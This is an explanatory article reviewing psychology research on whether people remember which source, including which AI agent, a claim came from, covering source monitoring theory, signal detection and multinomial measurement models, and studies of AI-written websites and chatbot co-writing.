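# Can People Keep Track of Which AI a Belief Came From When Trusted and Adversarial Sources Mix?

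## What does it mean to keep track of where a belief came from?

Psychologists call the mental processes by which people decide where a memory or belief came from source monitoring. People do it when they try to recall whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it, or whether they heard a story from a friend or read it in a newspaper. It now matters in practice for people who work with AI, because they increasingly read text from several systems at once, and those systems do not all deserve the same trust.

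An analyst at a shipping insurer might start each day with a one-page summary written by four AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task with little supervision). One agent covers port authority notices, one ship positions, one the trade press and one local discussion forums. A hostile party has been planting posts in the forums, and the forum agent passes them on in the same neutral tone as the rest of the summary. One Monday the summary includes a false claim that a certain terminal will close for repairs at the end of the month. A week later, a client asks about routes. The analyst remembers the claim and, without looking it up, advises the client to avoid the terminal.

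The summary is a mixed feed, meaning a single stream of messages in which output from trusted and adversarial sources appears together. A trusted source is one the reader has good reason to rely on, even if it is sometimes wrong, as when the port authority agent misreads a date. An adversarial source tries to make the reader believe or do something against the reader's interest. The forum agent isn't trying to do this, but the party feeding it is, so for the analyst the two amount to one adversarial source.

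### Three abilities that can come apart

The analyst needed to tell the sources apart while reading, noticing on the first Monday that the closure claim came from the forum agent, and to remember that source a week later. The analyst also needed to give the claim the weight its source deserves, which is very little for an unconfirmed forum post about a terminal closure. A careful reader may do all three without noticing that they are separate abilities, but a person can have one without the others.

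People can use a distinction between sources and forget it almost at once. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a colour word in black type and a coloured square appeared one after the other, each for about a sixth of a second, and participants said whether the two matched. After 48 rounds, the experimenters asked without warning what colour the square had been. Participants had matched the colours easily, but when the square had come second, they were just as likely to pick the colour the word had named as the square's actual colour. They remembered both colours but not which had come from the word and which from the square. Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* and found the same rapid forgetting, for words as well as squares.

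A coloured square is very different from a shipping report, and people in the original experiment did much better when the square came first. The comparison still applies because the participants had no reason to expect the question, and readers of a morning summary rarely expect anyone to ask them where item nine came from.

Source memory for ordinary sentences lasts longer, though not much longer. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students product claims labelled either "Advertisement" or with the name of an invented product-testing institute. The students rated the advertisers' claims as less credible while the labels were in view. After a number task of about ten minutes, the labels influenced their ratings far less, and the students remembered little of which label had gone with which claim.

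People can remember where a claim came from and still give it the wrong weight. An analyst might recall that the forum agent supplied the closure claim and still act on it, having never heard about the planted posts. In principle, the analyst could also forget which agent made the claim but still sense that something about it was off. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* suggests that people attach a coarse mark, "expected" or "surprising", to what they see, and can later recall the mark without the scene that prompted it. This is one possible reading of the data. If it is right, a vague sense of doubt could partly make up for forgetting the source, provided the claim raised doubt in the first place.

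How much weight does a claim deserve once someone has forgotten its source? Philosophers call a version of this the problem of forgotten defeat, where a "defeater" is a reason to doubt. Suppose the analyst knew on the first Monday that the forum agent was compromised, half-believed the closure claim anyway, and by the second Monday had forgotten the reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes an ongoing disagreement over whether the belief is now justified. Senor holds that a belief should not become justified merely because someone has retained it, and Jackson puts the point as "garbage in, garbage out". On the other side, Feldman and McGrath point out that the believer may now have only reasons to believe, or at least no reason to stop. Feldman and Conee, and also Lackey, add that people who know they form beliefs carefully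 have some support for a memory of uncertain origin.

That last argument is weaker for the analyst than for most people. Being careful about what one takes in is good evidence for an old belief only if the care worked, and a reader who knows that part of the daily feed is hostile has less reason to assume it did. The other considerations are harder to settle, but by the second Monday the false closure and a true one feel the same to the analyst, and neither camp supposes otherwise.

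### How people infer a source

The dominant account of how people identify where a memory came from is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed in *Source Monitoring*. In an encyclopedia entry of the same title, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain that a mental experience typically comes with no single label that specifies what it is, so people work out its source from the various features that come to mind.

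These features include perceptual details, such as a voice, a colour or a typeface; context, such as the place, the time, and what came before and after; feelings, such as irritation at something the person read; and traces of what the person was thinking at the time. Memories of imagined events, for example, tend to have less perceptual and spatial detail than memories of real ones, and more traces of the effort of imagining, so people tend to conclude that a scene they remember vividly really happened. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) gives the example of working out who told a joke. If Chris has a deeper voice than Alex, and someone remembers hearing the joke in a deep voice, then Chris probably told it.

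The reliability of these inferences depends on how much memories from different sources differ, and their features generally overlap. Johnson and Mitchell note, for example, that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People also add material of their own. In a 1970s study that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he broke it. They had inferred that it broke and then attributed the inference to the speaker.

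People make most source judgements quickly, without deliberate thought, but they can also make them slowly, by recalling further facts and reasoning from them. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that night. The analyst might correct a memory the same way after recalling that the port authority agent was offline that Monday. But people usually make this effort only when a mistake would have serious consequences, and the analyst has to suspect a mistake before thinking of those consequences.

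When the remembered features don't settle where a claim came from, people fall back on how familiar it feels, how easily it comes to mind, and which source would plausibly have made it. Text from AI systems pushes them towards this fallback. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people often misremembered what they had written with a chatbot's help, and argues that text in which human and machine contributions look alike offers few distinctive cues to its source. The analyst's summary is a strong case, because all four agents write in the same typeface and tone, on the same page, at the same hour. Printing the agent's name beside each item would help while the analyst reads. Afterwards, on the framework's account, the name is one more feature of the episode, which the analyst may or may not remember along with the claim.

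Source errors are hard to notice from the inside because accurate and mistaken attributions arise through the same mechanisms. Mitchell and MacPherson discuss "context borrowing", in which features of a real event mix into the memory of a related one and produce a rich and convincing false memory. Similarly, an analyst who has read dozens of genuine port notices might remember the false closure as having looked like an official notice.

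### Item memory, source memory and source guessing

Three terms distinguish the parts of this process. Item memory is remembering that you have encountered a statement before, as when a dinner guest recognizes a joke that someone has started telling. Source memory is remembering who or what presented the statement, as when the guest recalls that Chris told the joke on the train. Source guessing is inferring the source from plausibility or expectation when source memory fails. For example, if the guest doesn't remember who told the joke, but it is a pun and Alex is fond of puns, the guest might infer that Alex told it.

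People can name the right source by guessing. If Alex tells most of the puns, the guest will often name Alex correctly without remembering the occasion, and will perhaps feel no different from someone who remembers. This is a sensible strategy in everyday life, since what people say does tend to fit who they are. Bell and colleagues observe that the accuracy of such guesses depends on whether the world matches expectations. Because a guess can be right, a correct answer to "who told you that?" is poor evidence of source memory, and researchers use statistical models to separate memory from guessing.

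Source memory can also be partial. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, describe a person who has forgotten that a fact about volleyball came from ChatGPT but still knows that some AI wrote it. That person will guess among AI systems and leave Wikipedia out. For the analyst, knowing only that a claim came from "one of the agents that read public posts" would be nearly as good as knowing which one. (In their own experiment people recognised the statements well and remembered almost nothing about the websites that had carried them.)

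Source memory is usually weaker than memory for the statement itself, partly because it needs more information. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that a vague sense of familiarity is enough to recognise a statement, but naming its source takes a more complete and differentiated memory. They review experiments in which researchers varied how long people had to answer. Information about whether an item was old became available earlier than information about its source. Reanalyses cast doubt on the first of these results, but a stricter experiment then found the same order. When they began their own study, it was still unclear whether the search for the source begins only once recognition is complete or overlaps with it.

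Source memory also depends on the person connecting, while reading, a claim to the details that identify its source, and anything that disturbs this does lasting damage. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites evidence that poor attention during reading harms source memory more than recognition. Confusion is also more likely when sources resemble each other, events recur, or delays are long, according to research reviewed in *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*. All three conditions are present when someone reads a daily summary by four similar agents and tries to recall it a week later.

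People may also not record the source. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* draws on work suggesting that people don't tag most of their beliefs with a source when they acquire them, even when the source's reliability influenced whether they believed. They reconstruct the source later, if someone asks. The right answer is often unclear. Someone who expects rain after watching a forecast may have got the belief from the map, the presenter's words or an inference that combined them. The analyst's summary involves a further source, since the forum agent is repeating what somebody else posted.

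Weak source memory is not inevitable. Guo, Shubeck and Hu (2021), in *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory*, review studies in which item and source memory rise together, trade off against each other or vary independently. They adopt the view that "item" and "source" differ mainly in where attention falls. Readers normally attend to what a message says, so its content becomes the item and its origin becomes background. An analyst who read the summary while attending to which agent each report came from might well remember the agents better, but would probably remember less of what they reported in cases where the two kinds of memory trade off.

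### Unreliable sources and adversarial ones

Merely unreliable sources and adversarial sources are bad for different reasons. Bell and colleagues divide a source's credibility into competence, meaning the knowledge and ability to judge correctly, and trustworthiness, which depends on whether the source seems to have an interest in misleading. A merely unreliable agent lacks competence. It misreads tables and confuses ports with similar names, and because it makes these errors without regard to what would convince the analyst, some of them will look odd. An adversarial source may be highly competent but is untrustworthy, and it can use its competence to manipulate the cues that readers use to infer a source.

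Plausibility is one of those cues. When the students in the advertising experiment no longer remembered a claim's label, they tended to attribute the claim to advertising if it sounded doubtful, and were less inclined to do so if it sounded credible. Judging the source by plausibility works tolerably well against a merely unreliable source, because it catches errors that look odd, but a hostile source can choose claims that sound right. A terminal closing for repairs is routine shipping news, so an analyst who has forgotten where the claim came from will tend to credit it to the port authority agent. The analyst may also misremember a true but startling report from the port authority as something from the forums.

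The other cue is style. People confuse sources more easily when the sources are alike, and an adversary can imitate a trusted source. The nearest everyday parallel is the native advertisement, which copies the language and design of the editorial pages around it and which Bell and colleagues describe as easy to confuse with those pages. In the analyst's case, the hostile party needs little effort to blend in, because the forum agent rewrites every planted post in the house style.

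It is uncertain how far the memory research applies to such an opponent. Many of its experiments use sources with no stake in the outcome. In the one by Tanyas and colleagues, the two "sources" were the top and bottom of a screen. Advertising is a closer match because advertisers want to persuade, but the US Federal Trade Commission requires them to disclose that an advertisement is one, close to the message. Someone who plants posts in a forum makes no such disclosure, and even an accurate label on the analyst's summary would name only the agent that passed the claim along.

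## How do researchers measure whether people know the source?

Suppose the insurer wants to test whether its analyst can recognise claims that came through the compromised forum agent. It takes 200 items from old summaries, removes the agents' names, and asks the analyst to mark each item "adversarial" or "trusted". The share of adversarial items the analyst catches is not enough to measure this ability, because someone who marks all 200 items adversarial would get a perfect score without telling the two kinds apart.

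Counting correct answers across all the items only partly fixes this. If half the items are adversarial, a reader who marks everything adversarial scores 50%, which at least looks like guesswork. But if only 20 of the 200 are adversarial, a reader who marks everything trusted scores 90%. The score depends on the mix of items as well as on the reader. It also counts passing a planted claim on to a client the same as throwing out a genuine port notice, though the two mistakes have different consequences.

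Researchers score adversarial and trusted items separately, then use a statistical model to separate knowledge of the source from a readiness to say "adversarial". They usually use signal detection theory when people judge a text in front of them. For memory tests, they more often use a multinomial model, which also accounts for people guessing whether they saw the item.

### Signal detection theory

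Signal detection theory grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar and on detecting faint sounds and lights. It assumes that each item gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is. Adversarial items seem more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some trusted items look odd. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with trusted items on the left and adversarial items on the right.

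Because the curves overlap, no cut-off separates the items perfectly. The reader has to choose a level of suspicion, called the criterion, and call everything above it adversarial. The hit rate, H, is the share of adversarial items above the criterion, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of trusted items above it. A reader who lowers the criterion catches more planted claims but also wrongly calls more trusted items adversarial.

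Two formulas recover the position of the curves and of the criterion from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reader cannot tell the sources apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a reader who needs a lot of evidence before calling something adversarial, and negative for one who needs little.

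For example, two readers might each judge 100 adversarial and 100 trusted items. The first correctly identifies 69 of the adversarial items and mislabels 31 of the trusted ones as adversarial. Since z(.69) is about 0.5 and z(.31) is about −0.5, d′ is about 1 and c is 0. The second identifies only 50 adversarial items and mislabels 16 trusted ones. Since z(.50) is 0 and z(.16) is about −1, d′ is again about 1, but c is about 0.5.

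The two readers separate the sources equally well, but the second has a much lower hit rate because they are stricter about what counts as adversarial. Overall accuracy also makes the second reader look slightly worse, at 67% compared with 69% for the first. Which reader an employer should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the employer wants the second reader to catch more planted claims, asking them to be less strict would be enough. Training in how to spot those claims would address difficulty in telling the sources apart, which both readers have to the same degree.

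The reader who marks everything adversarial has H = F = 1. Because z is infinite at 1, researchers adjust such rates slightly before they calculate. With both rates at .99, d′ is 0 and c is −2.33, which indicates no ability to tell adversarial from trusted sources and an extreme bias toward answering "adversarial."

These formulas hold only if the two curves have the same width. The widths may differ in a mixed feed where some planted claims are crude and others are excellent, and then d′ will shift somewhat as the criterion moves. Sensitivity also depends on how similar the sources are. If an adversary learns to write like the port authority, the two curves move closer together and the same analyst's d′ falls.

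### Separating memory from guessing

In a memory test, the insurer might wait a week after the analyst reads the summaries, then mix old claims with new ones and ask whether each is from an adversarial source, from a trusted source, or new. This test leaves more room for error because the analyst can guess whether a claim is old, where it came from, or both.

One common score is the share of correct source answers among the items that people recognise. Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022), in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring*, point out that this still mixes source memory with source guessing. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, offered a family of models to pull the two apart, and Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published the version most researchers now use in 1996. It has four basic parameters, each a probability:

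- D is the probability of item memory for an old claim.
- d is the probability of source memory for a claim the person recognises.
- b is the probability of guessing "old" when the person doesn't know whether the claim is old or new.
- a is the probability that source guessing lands on one particular source, here the adversarial one.

The d in this model is a probability between 0 and 1, unlike d′, which is a distance and can exceed 1.

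The model is a tree of possible routes to each answer. Suppose the test includes 100 adversarial claims. With D at .80, the analyst recognises 80 of them, and with d at .30, remembers the source of 24 of those 80. The analyst guesses the source of the other 56 and, with a at .50, calls 28 "adversarial" and 28 "trusted". With b at .20, the analyst calls 16 of the 20 unrecognised claims "new", guesses that the other four are old, and splits those four evenly between the two sources.

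That makes 54 correct answers, of which only 24 came from source memory. As an equation, the probability of a correct answer for an adversarial claim is the sum of the three routes to it:

P("adversarial") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·a

When an analyst recognises a claim, they remember its source with probability d and otherwise guess "adversarial" with probability a. If the claim came from an adversarial source, they answer "adversarial" with probability d + (1 − d)a, because they can either remember the source or guess it. If it came from a trusted source, they give that answer with probability (1 − d)a, because they have to forget the source and then guess wrongly.

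A test with only adversarial items could not separate d from a. Suppose an analyst remembers the source of 30% of items (d = .30) and guesses "adversarial" for half of the rest (a = .50). She answers "adversarial" for .30 + .70 × .50 = 65% of the adversarial items. A second analyst who remembers no sources but guesses "adversarial" 65% of the time gets the same score. They differ on trusted items, where the first wrongly answers "adversarial" for .70 × .50 = 35% and the second for 65%. If source memory is equally good for both sources, d is the rate of correct "adversarial" answers minus the rate of wrong ones, which is .30 for the first analyst and 0 for the second.

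People may well remember the adversarial source better or worse than the reliable one. If so, d needs a separate value for each source, and the subtraction no longer works. Researchers can use the new claims to see how people guess. When someone wrongly calls a new claim old and names a source for it, the answer must be a guess, since there was no source to remember. If people attribute most of these claims to the adversarial source, they probably also favor that source when they guess about old claims.

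Schaper and colleagues' data show that guessing can reverse which of two scores is higher. Their participants studied names of household objects, each paired with a room. Half the pairs were expected, such as a frying pan in the kitchen, and half were unexpected, such as shampoo in the kitchen. One group of 72 people later gave the right room for 1,632 of 2,304 expected pairs and 1,483 of 2,304 unexpected ones. They also wrongly called 227 new objects old, and put 160 of those in the expected room. After correcting for guessing, the estimate of d was .48 for expected rooms and .83 for unexpected ones.

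The first estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from .08 to .79. When people's guesses are usually right, they make few errors that researchers can use to estimate what they remembered. The group had also chosen to restudy more of the unexpected pairs, which may have widened the gap.

Schaper and colleagues found that people can be wrong about which sources they will remember better. The same 72 people, asked just after they saw each pair, predicted better memory for the expected rooms. A second group, who had to try to recall each room before predicting, did not expect a clear difference. A reader's assurance that "I'd remember if that came from the forums" is therefore weak evidence, especially if the reader hasn't yet tried to recall the source.

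#### What the model has to assume

A computer estimates the parameters by searching for the values that best fit how often people gave each answer. With two sources, the test has three kinds of item (adversarial, trusted and new) and three possible answers to each. Because the shares of the three answers must add up to 100%, each kind of item provides two independent numbers, for a total of six. A full model would have eight parameters: item memory for each kind of item, source memory for each source, the tendency to guess "old", and separate source guessing for recognised and unrecognised items. Six numbers aren't enough to determine eight parameters, so researchers have to treat some of the parameters as equal.

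People sometimes know that they haven't seen a claim before, as when the analyst thinks "I would have remembered a strike at Rotterdam". This is item memory for new claims. Schaper and colleagues set it equal to item memory for one of the sources and used a single rate of source guessing throughout, which left exactly six parameters. In *Trustworthy Tricksters*, Süssenbach, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2016) made item memory equal for all three kinds of item. Their "sources" were descriptions of a person's behaviour as trustworthy or untrustworthy, which brings the method close to the case of a mixed feed. Their stricter assumption left fewer parameters than independent data points, so they could test whether the model fitted the answers, and it fitted well.

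A model can fit the data well even if its assumptions are false. If people guess "adversarial" more often about claims they recognise than about claims they don't, a model with one guessing rate will count some of that bias as memory. Pooling people's answers can also hide differences between them. A pooled d of .50 could mean that everyone remembers half the sources or that half the people remember all of them. Schaper and colleagues therefore estimated values for each participant, while Metzger and colleagues pooled the answers of all 101 people in their study of AI and human websites.

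### Remembering the kind of source

A measure that counts only exact answers misses partial source memory, where someone knows what kind of source made a claim but not which one. Confusing the port authority agent with the agent that tracks ships is usually harmless, but this measure scores it the same as confusing either of them with the forum agent.

Social psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied whether people sort one another by race and sex without meaning to. In *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*, Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) used a procedure now called "Who said what?". In their first experiment, 21 white students at a Harvard summer school listened to six men, three Black and three white, discussing how to publicise a play. Each man made six suggestions, and the students saw his photograph as he spoke. Afterwards the students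 matched each suggestion on a list of all 36 to a photograph, guessing where necessary.

The students attributed only about a third of the suggestions correctly, and the main result was the pattern of their mistakes. Someone who wrongly attributes a suggestion can pick either of two men of the same race as the real speaker or any of three men of the other race, so guessing should produce 50% more errors between races than within them. Taylor and colleagues corrected for this by counting each between-race error as two-thirds of an error. On average, the students made 12.36 within-race errors and a corrected 8.67 between-race errors. They had often forgotten which man spoke but remembered his race, or at least acted on it. Only one student reported using race as a deliberate memory strategy, and warning students about the test made no significant difference.

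Later researchers have used the same basic procedure with different speakers. According to *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, participants usually see eight people make a series of comments and then take a surprise test. There are generally at least 24 comments, so that participants make many mistakes. A surprise test is also useful for studying memory for AI sources, because it shows what readers remember when nobody has told them to pay attention to the source.

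*Who Do We Remember?*, a 2026 study that uses the procedure, counts only mistakes, because correct answers could come from memory for the speaker, memory for the category, guessing, or some combination. But the number of mistakes depends on all of these too. Suppose an analyst reads a feed with three adversarial and three trusted agents, and recognises every claim in the test. The analyst remembers the exact agent for 10% of the claims. For 40% of the remaining claims, they remember only whether the agent was adversarial or trusted, and for the rest they guess at random.

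This analyst names the right agent 31% of the time, a wrong agent of the right kind 42% of the time, and an agent of the wrong kind 27% of the time. Taylor and colleagues' correction reduces the 27% to 18%, so the difference between the two error rates is 24 percentage points. Suppose that memory for the exact agent rises from 10% to 55%, while memory for the kind of agent stays the same among claims whose exact agent the analyst doesn't remember. Both error rates fall, and the difference shrinks to 12 points. Judged by this difference, the analyst seems half as good as before at remembering which kind of agent made a claim, although that ability hasn't changed.

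Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, solved this by extending the multinomial model. Their version separates memory for the statement, the exact person and the person's category, along with three kinds of guessing. The model assumes that people who recognise a statement may remember who said it. If they don't, they may still remember the category and guess among its members. If they remember neither, they guess the category first and then the person. Klauer and Wegener checked in five experiments that the model could separate these processes.

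For the imaginary analyst, the model would separately recover the 10% for memory of the exact agent and the 40% for memory of the kind of agent. The 40% is the more useful figure, but it has little effect on the overall score of 31%. With no memory for the kind of agent, the analyst would still name the right agent 25% of the time, so that memory adds only six points. It has a larger effect on the proportion of claims that the analyst places on the right side, which rises from 55% to 73%.

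Many experiments can't distinguish memory for a specific source from memory for the kind of source, because they use only one source of each kind. Symeonidou, Lee and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory*, point out that participants in studies of emotional sources typically saw words on one pleasant, one unpleasant and one neutral picture. Someone who remembered only "something unpleasant" could then choose the right picture every time. Their study used pictures of three lakes, three rubbish dumps and three car races, so it could detect when someone remembered seeing a rubbish dump but not which one.

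If an experiment has only one trusted and one adversarial source, good performance may mean that people remember the particular source, or just that they remember it was a bad one. Remembering that it was bad may be enough to decide whether to believe a claim, but an operator who has to trace the claim back and shut down the agent responsible needs to know exactly which source it came from. Papers use different letters for these two kinds of memory. Symeonidou and colleagues use d for the exact source and P for its category, whereas Metzger and colleagues use c for the exact source and d for its category.

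### Is source memory all-or-none or graded?

In the multinomial model, a person who recognises a claim either remembers its source or has no information about it and guesses. Researchers call this a threshold model because memory helps only if it crosses a threshold. Signal detection theory treats memory as graded, so the analyst might have a strong impression that a claim came from the forums, a weak one, or a faint one that is misleading. Psychologists have argued for decades about which model is right.

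Researchers use a graph called an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion changes. They can draw one by asking people how sure they are of each answer. Counting only the "certainly adversarial" answers as adversarial judgments gives one point, with few hits and few false alarms. Adding the "probably adversarial" answers gives a second point with more of both, and so on. Researchers can also shift the criterion itself, for example by paying people more for correctly identifying adversarial items in one round and trusted items in the next.

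Someone with no source memory produces the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. With graded memory, the line curves smoothly above the diagonal. With all-or-none memory, the line is straight, because a person who recognises a claim has a hit rate of d + (1 − d)a and a false alarm rate of (1 − d)a. The hit rate is therefore the false alarm rate plus d, however the person guesses.

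The first reader in the signal detection example, with 69% hits and 31% false alarms, fits either picture. Graded memory with d′ of about 1 would produce those figures, and so would all-or-none memory with d = .38. The two accounts part company if the reader becomes more reluctant to accuse:

| False accusations of trusted items | Adversarial items caught if memory is graded (d′ ≈ 1) | Adversarial items caught if memory is all-or-none (d = .38) |
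|---|---|---|
| 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 16% | 50% | 54% |
| 2% | 14% | 40% |

The difference is only four percentage points at moderate criteria, which would be hard to detect in a small experiment, but it is large at a very strict criterion. All-or-none readers can avoid nearly all false accusations by accusing only when they remember the source, and still catch more than a third of the planted claims. Graded readers can avoid as many only by giving up most of those catches. This would matter a good deal when adversarial messages are rare and false accusations accumulate.

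Source ROCs have not settled whether source memory has a threshold. In 1999 Andrew Yonelinas reported source ROCs that were close to straight, as a threshold would predict. Scott Slotnick and Chad Dodson replied in 2005 that the ROCs are curved when the analysis includes only items that people recognise with high confidence. People tend to know nothing about the source of an item they barely recognise, so including such items adds guesses, which fall on the diagonal, and can make the ROC look straighter than it is for well-recognised items.

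Confidence ratings can also mislead, because a cautious person who remembers the source perfectly well may still tick "probably". Enough answers like this will bend the ROC of an all-or-none memory. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994), in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, had already questioned whether the standard ROC analysis suits source monitoring, which is more complicated than saying whether an item is old. Kinchla had criticised their model from the standpoint of signal detection theory, and they replied that it was a good approximation for measurement.

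That more modest claim has held up fairly well. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* reports five experiments that deliberately changed people's bias towards one answer or another, and fits both a threshold model and a signal detection model to the results. In both models, the changes showed up in the parameters meant to measure bias. The study concludes that the two models are about equally valid as measuring tools and suggests that they might be compatible in theory. For example, people might retain nothing about the source of some items and a graded impression of the source of the rest.

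A threshold model can therefore be useful even if memory is really graded, but comparisons across different levels of strictness need care. In the table's graded column, subtracting false accusations from hits gives .38 in the first row and .12 in the last. A researcher who took that difference as d would conclude that memory had dropped sharply, when the reader had only become stricter. Conversely, if memory is all-or-none, a researcher using d′ would see it rise from 1.0 to 1.8 down the table, even though the reader's memory had not changed.

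This is a particular risk in experiments on hostile sources, because a warning about an adversary may well make people more willing to call any item adversarial. A reported change in source memory is more convincing if guessing stayed about the same, or if both kinds of model lead to the same conclusion. This dispute matters less for findings of no source memory, because if people say "adversarial" equally often to adversarial and trusted items, both d and d′ are zero.

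## Do people remember which claims came from an AI, and from which AI?

Researchers have only recently applied these methods to AI sources. Metzger and colleagues had people read facts on AI and human websites and found that they remembered almost nothing about which site had shown which fact. Zindulka and colleagues had people write with a chatbot and asked them a week later what the chatbot had contributed. These participants remembered far more, but they were very inaccurate about ideas they had taken from the chatbot and written up in their own words.

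### Facts read on AI and human websites

Metzger and colleagues recruited 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50 and asked them to imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. Participants first read short descriptions of six websites. Three, such as ChatGPT, carry text written by AI, and three, such as Wikipedia, carry text written by people, but the experimenters didn't point out this division. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The experimenters paired statements with sites at random, separately for each participant, so a statement's content gave no clue to its source.

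After an unrelated task, participants took a surprise test on the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or named the site where they thought they had seen it. The multinomial model for "Who said what?" experiments then separated memory from guessing:

| What people remembered | Statements from AI sites | Statements from human sites |
|---|---|---|
| The statement itself | .79 | .79 |
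| The exact site, if they recognised the statement | .01 | .05 |
| Only whether the site was AI or human, if they had forgotten the exact site | .00 | .12 |

On these estimates, the average participant would recognise about 33 of the 42 statements from human sites. They would remember the exact site for one or two of these and the kind of site for about four more, and would guess the source of the rest. For the 42 statements from AI sites, they would guess the source nearly every time. Overall, they would put 57% of the recognised human-site statements and 51% of the recognised AI-site statements in the right category, compared with 50% by chance.

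The gap between the estimates of .00 (standard error .06) and .12 (standard error .05) could easily be chance, so it is not enough to conclude that people remember human sources better than AI ones.

Metzger and colleagues also caution that participants may have paid no attention to the websites. They forgot the individual sites almost as thoroughly as the categories, and someone who never looks at a site's name can't remember whether an AI wrote its text. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people notice AI authorship and then forget it. It does show what can happen when people read for content and nobody tells them that the source matters, which is probably how most people read a morning summary.

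An older experiment suggests that attention could make a large difference. *Specific- and Partial-Source Memory* (Simons, Dodson and colleagues, 2004) describes how 20 young adults heard two men and two women read 140 trivia sentences, while the speaker's photograph appeared on a screen. The experimenters asked participants to listen to the speaker's intonation and judge whether the speaker believed the sentence, but didn't mention a memory test.

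Item memory was .80, about the same as in the website experiment, but source memory was much better, at .27 for the exact speaker and .47 for the speaker's gender when participants had forgotten which speaker. The comparison is loose because a voice and a face are richer than a website screenshot, and there were four speakers rather than six sites. Still, people can evidently take in well over a hundred unconnected facts and remember a fair amount about who supplied them if their task makes them attend to the source.

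Repetition also helped people remember who said a sentence. A group with an average age of about 70 recognised the sentences as well as the young adults did, but scored only .07 for identifying the exact speaker and .23 for the speaker's gender. Another group of the same age, who heard every sentence three times from the same speaker, scored .24 for the exact speaker and .44 for gender. Readers of a news summary rarely get this help, since most items appear once.

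Metzger and colleagues plan to test attention more directly in a follow-up with American participants and more prominent sources. If people then remember whether a site was AI or human, they want to find out how page design and trust affect that memory. They cite earlier work on human sources in which less trusting people monitored sources more strictly. The same effect with AI sources would help people who read a mixed feed and know that part of it is hostile, but nobody has yet shown that it exists.

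### Work shared with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues instead tested whether people who produce something with an AI can later say what was theirs. They asked 184 British and American adults for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each idea was one to three keywords long. For half of the problems, participants had to copy their ideas from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and they worked alone.

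They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again copying half of the sentences from the chatbot and writing half themselves. An idea and its sentence could therefore come from the same source or from different ones.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. When they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. The screen showed the sentence but not the original keywords. Only 18 participants had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work.

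| Origin of the idea | Origin of the sentence | Recognised the work | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

People identified sources most accurately when they had worked entirely alone. They were least accurate about the source of an idea when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence. They were right 38% of the time in that case, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. They claimed most of these ideas as their own.

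Zindulka and colleagues explain this with the source monitoring framework. An idea is abstract and has little perceptual detail, so when memory is weak, people can easily feel that the idea was their own, especially after working to develop it into a sentence. A fluent sentence seems more like something from outside. The results of their multinomial model fit this account. People remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised, and when they had to guess, they chose AI for 43% of ideas but 60% of sentences.

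People also seem to judge where an idea came from partly by who wrote the sentence expressing it, which may help explain why mixed work is hardest. When they had written the sentence themselves, they credited the chatbot with 38% of the ideas it had supplied and 8% of the ideas it hadn't. When the chatbot had written the sentence, those figures were 79% and 36%.

Treating them as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.1 for ideas in people's own sentences and 1.2 for ideas in the chatbot's sentences. People could tell their own ideas from the chatbot's about equally well in both cases, but they answered "AI" more readily when the chatbot had written the sentence (their criterion fell from about 0.9 to −0.2). The calculation is rough because it treats every error as a wrong attribution. Judgements about sentences show the same pattern more weakly, with a d′ of about 2.2 when the idea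 was the person's own and 2.0 when it was the chatbot's.

If this is right, mixing the work doesn't weaken people's memory for ideas any more than leaving both steps to the chatbot does, but it makes the sentence a misleading clue to where the idea came from. When the chatbot did both steps, people who relied on the sentence got the right answer, so the 79% probably overstates what they remembered. The multinomial model couldn't detect this shift in guessing because it used one guessing rate for all ideas, whoever had written the sentence.

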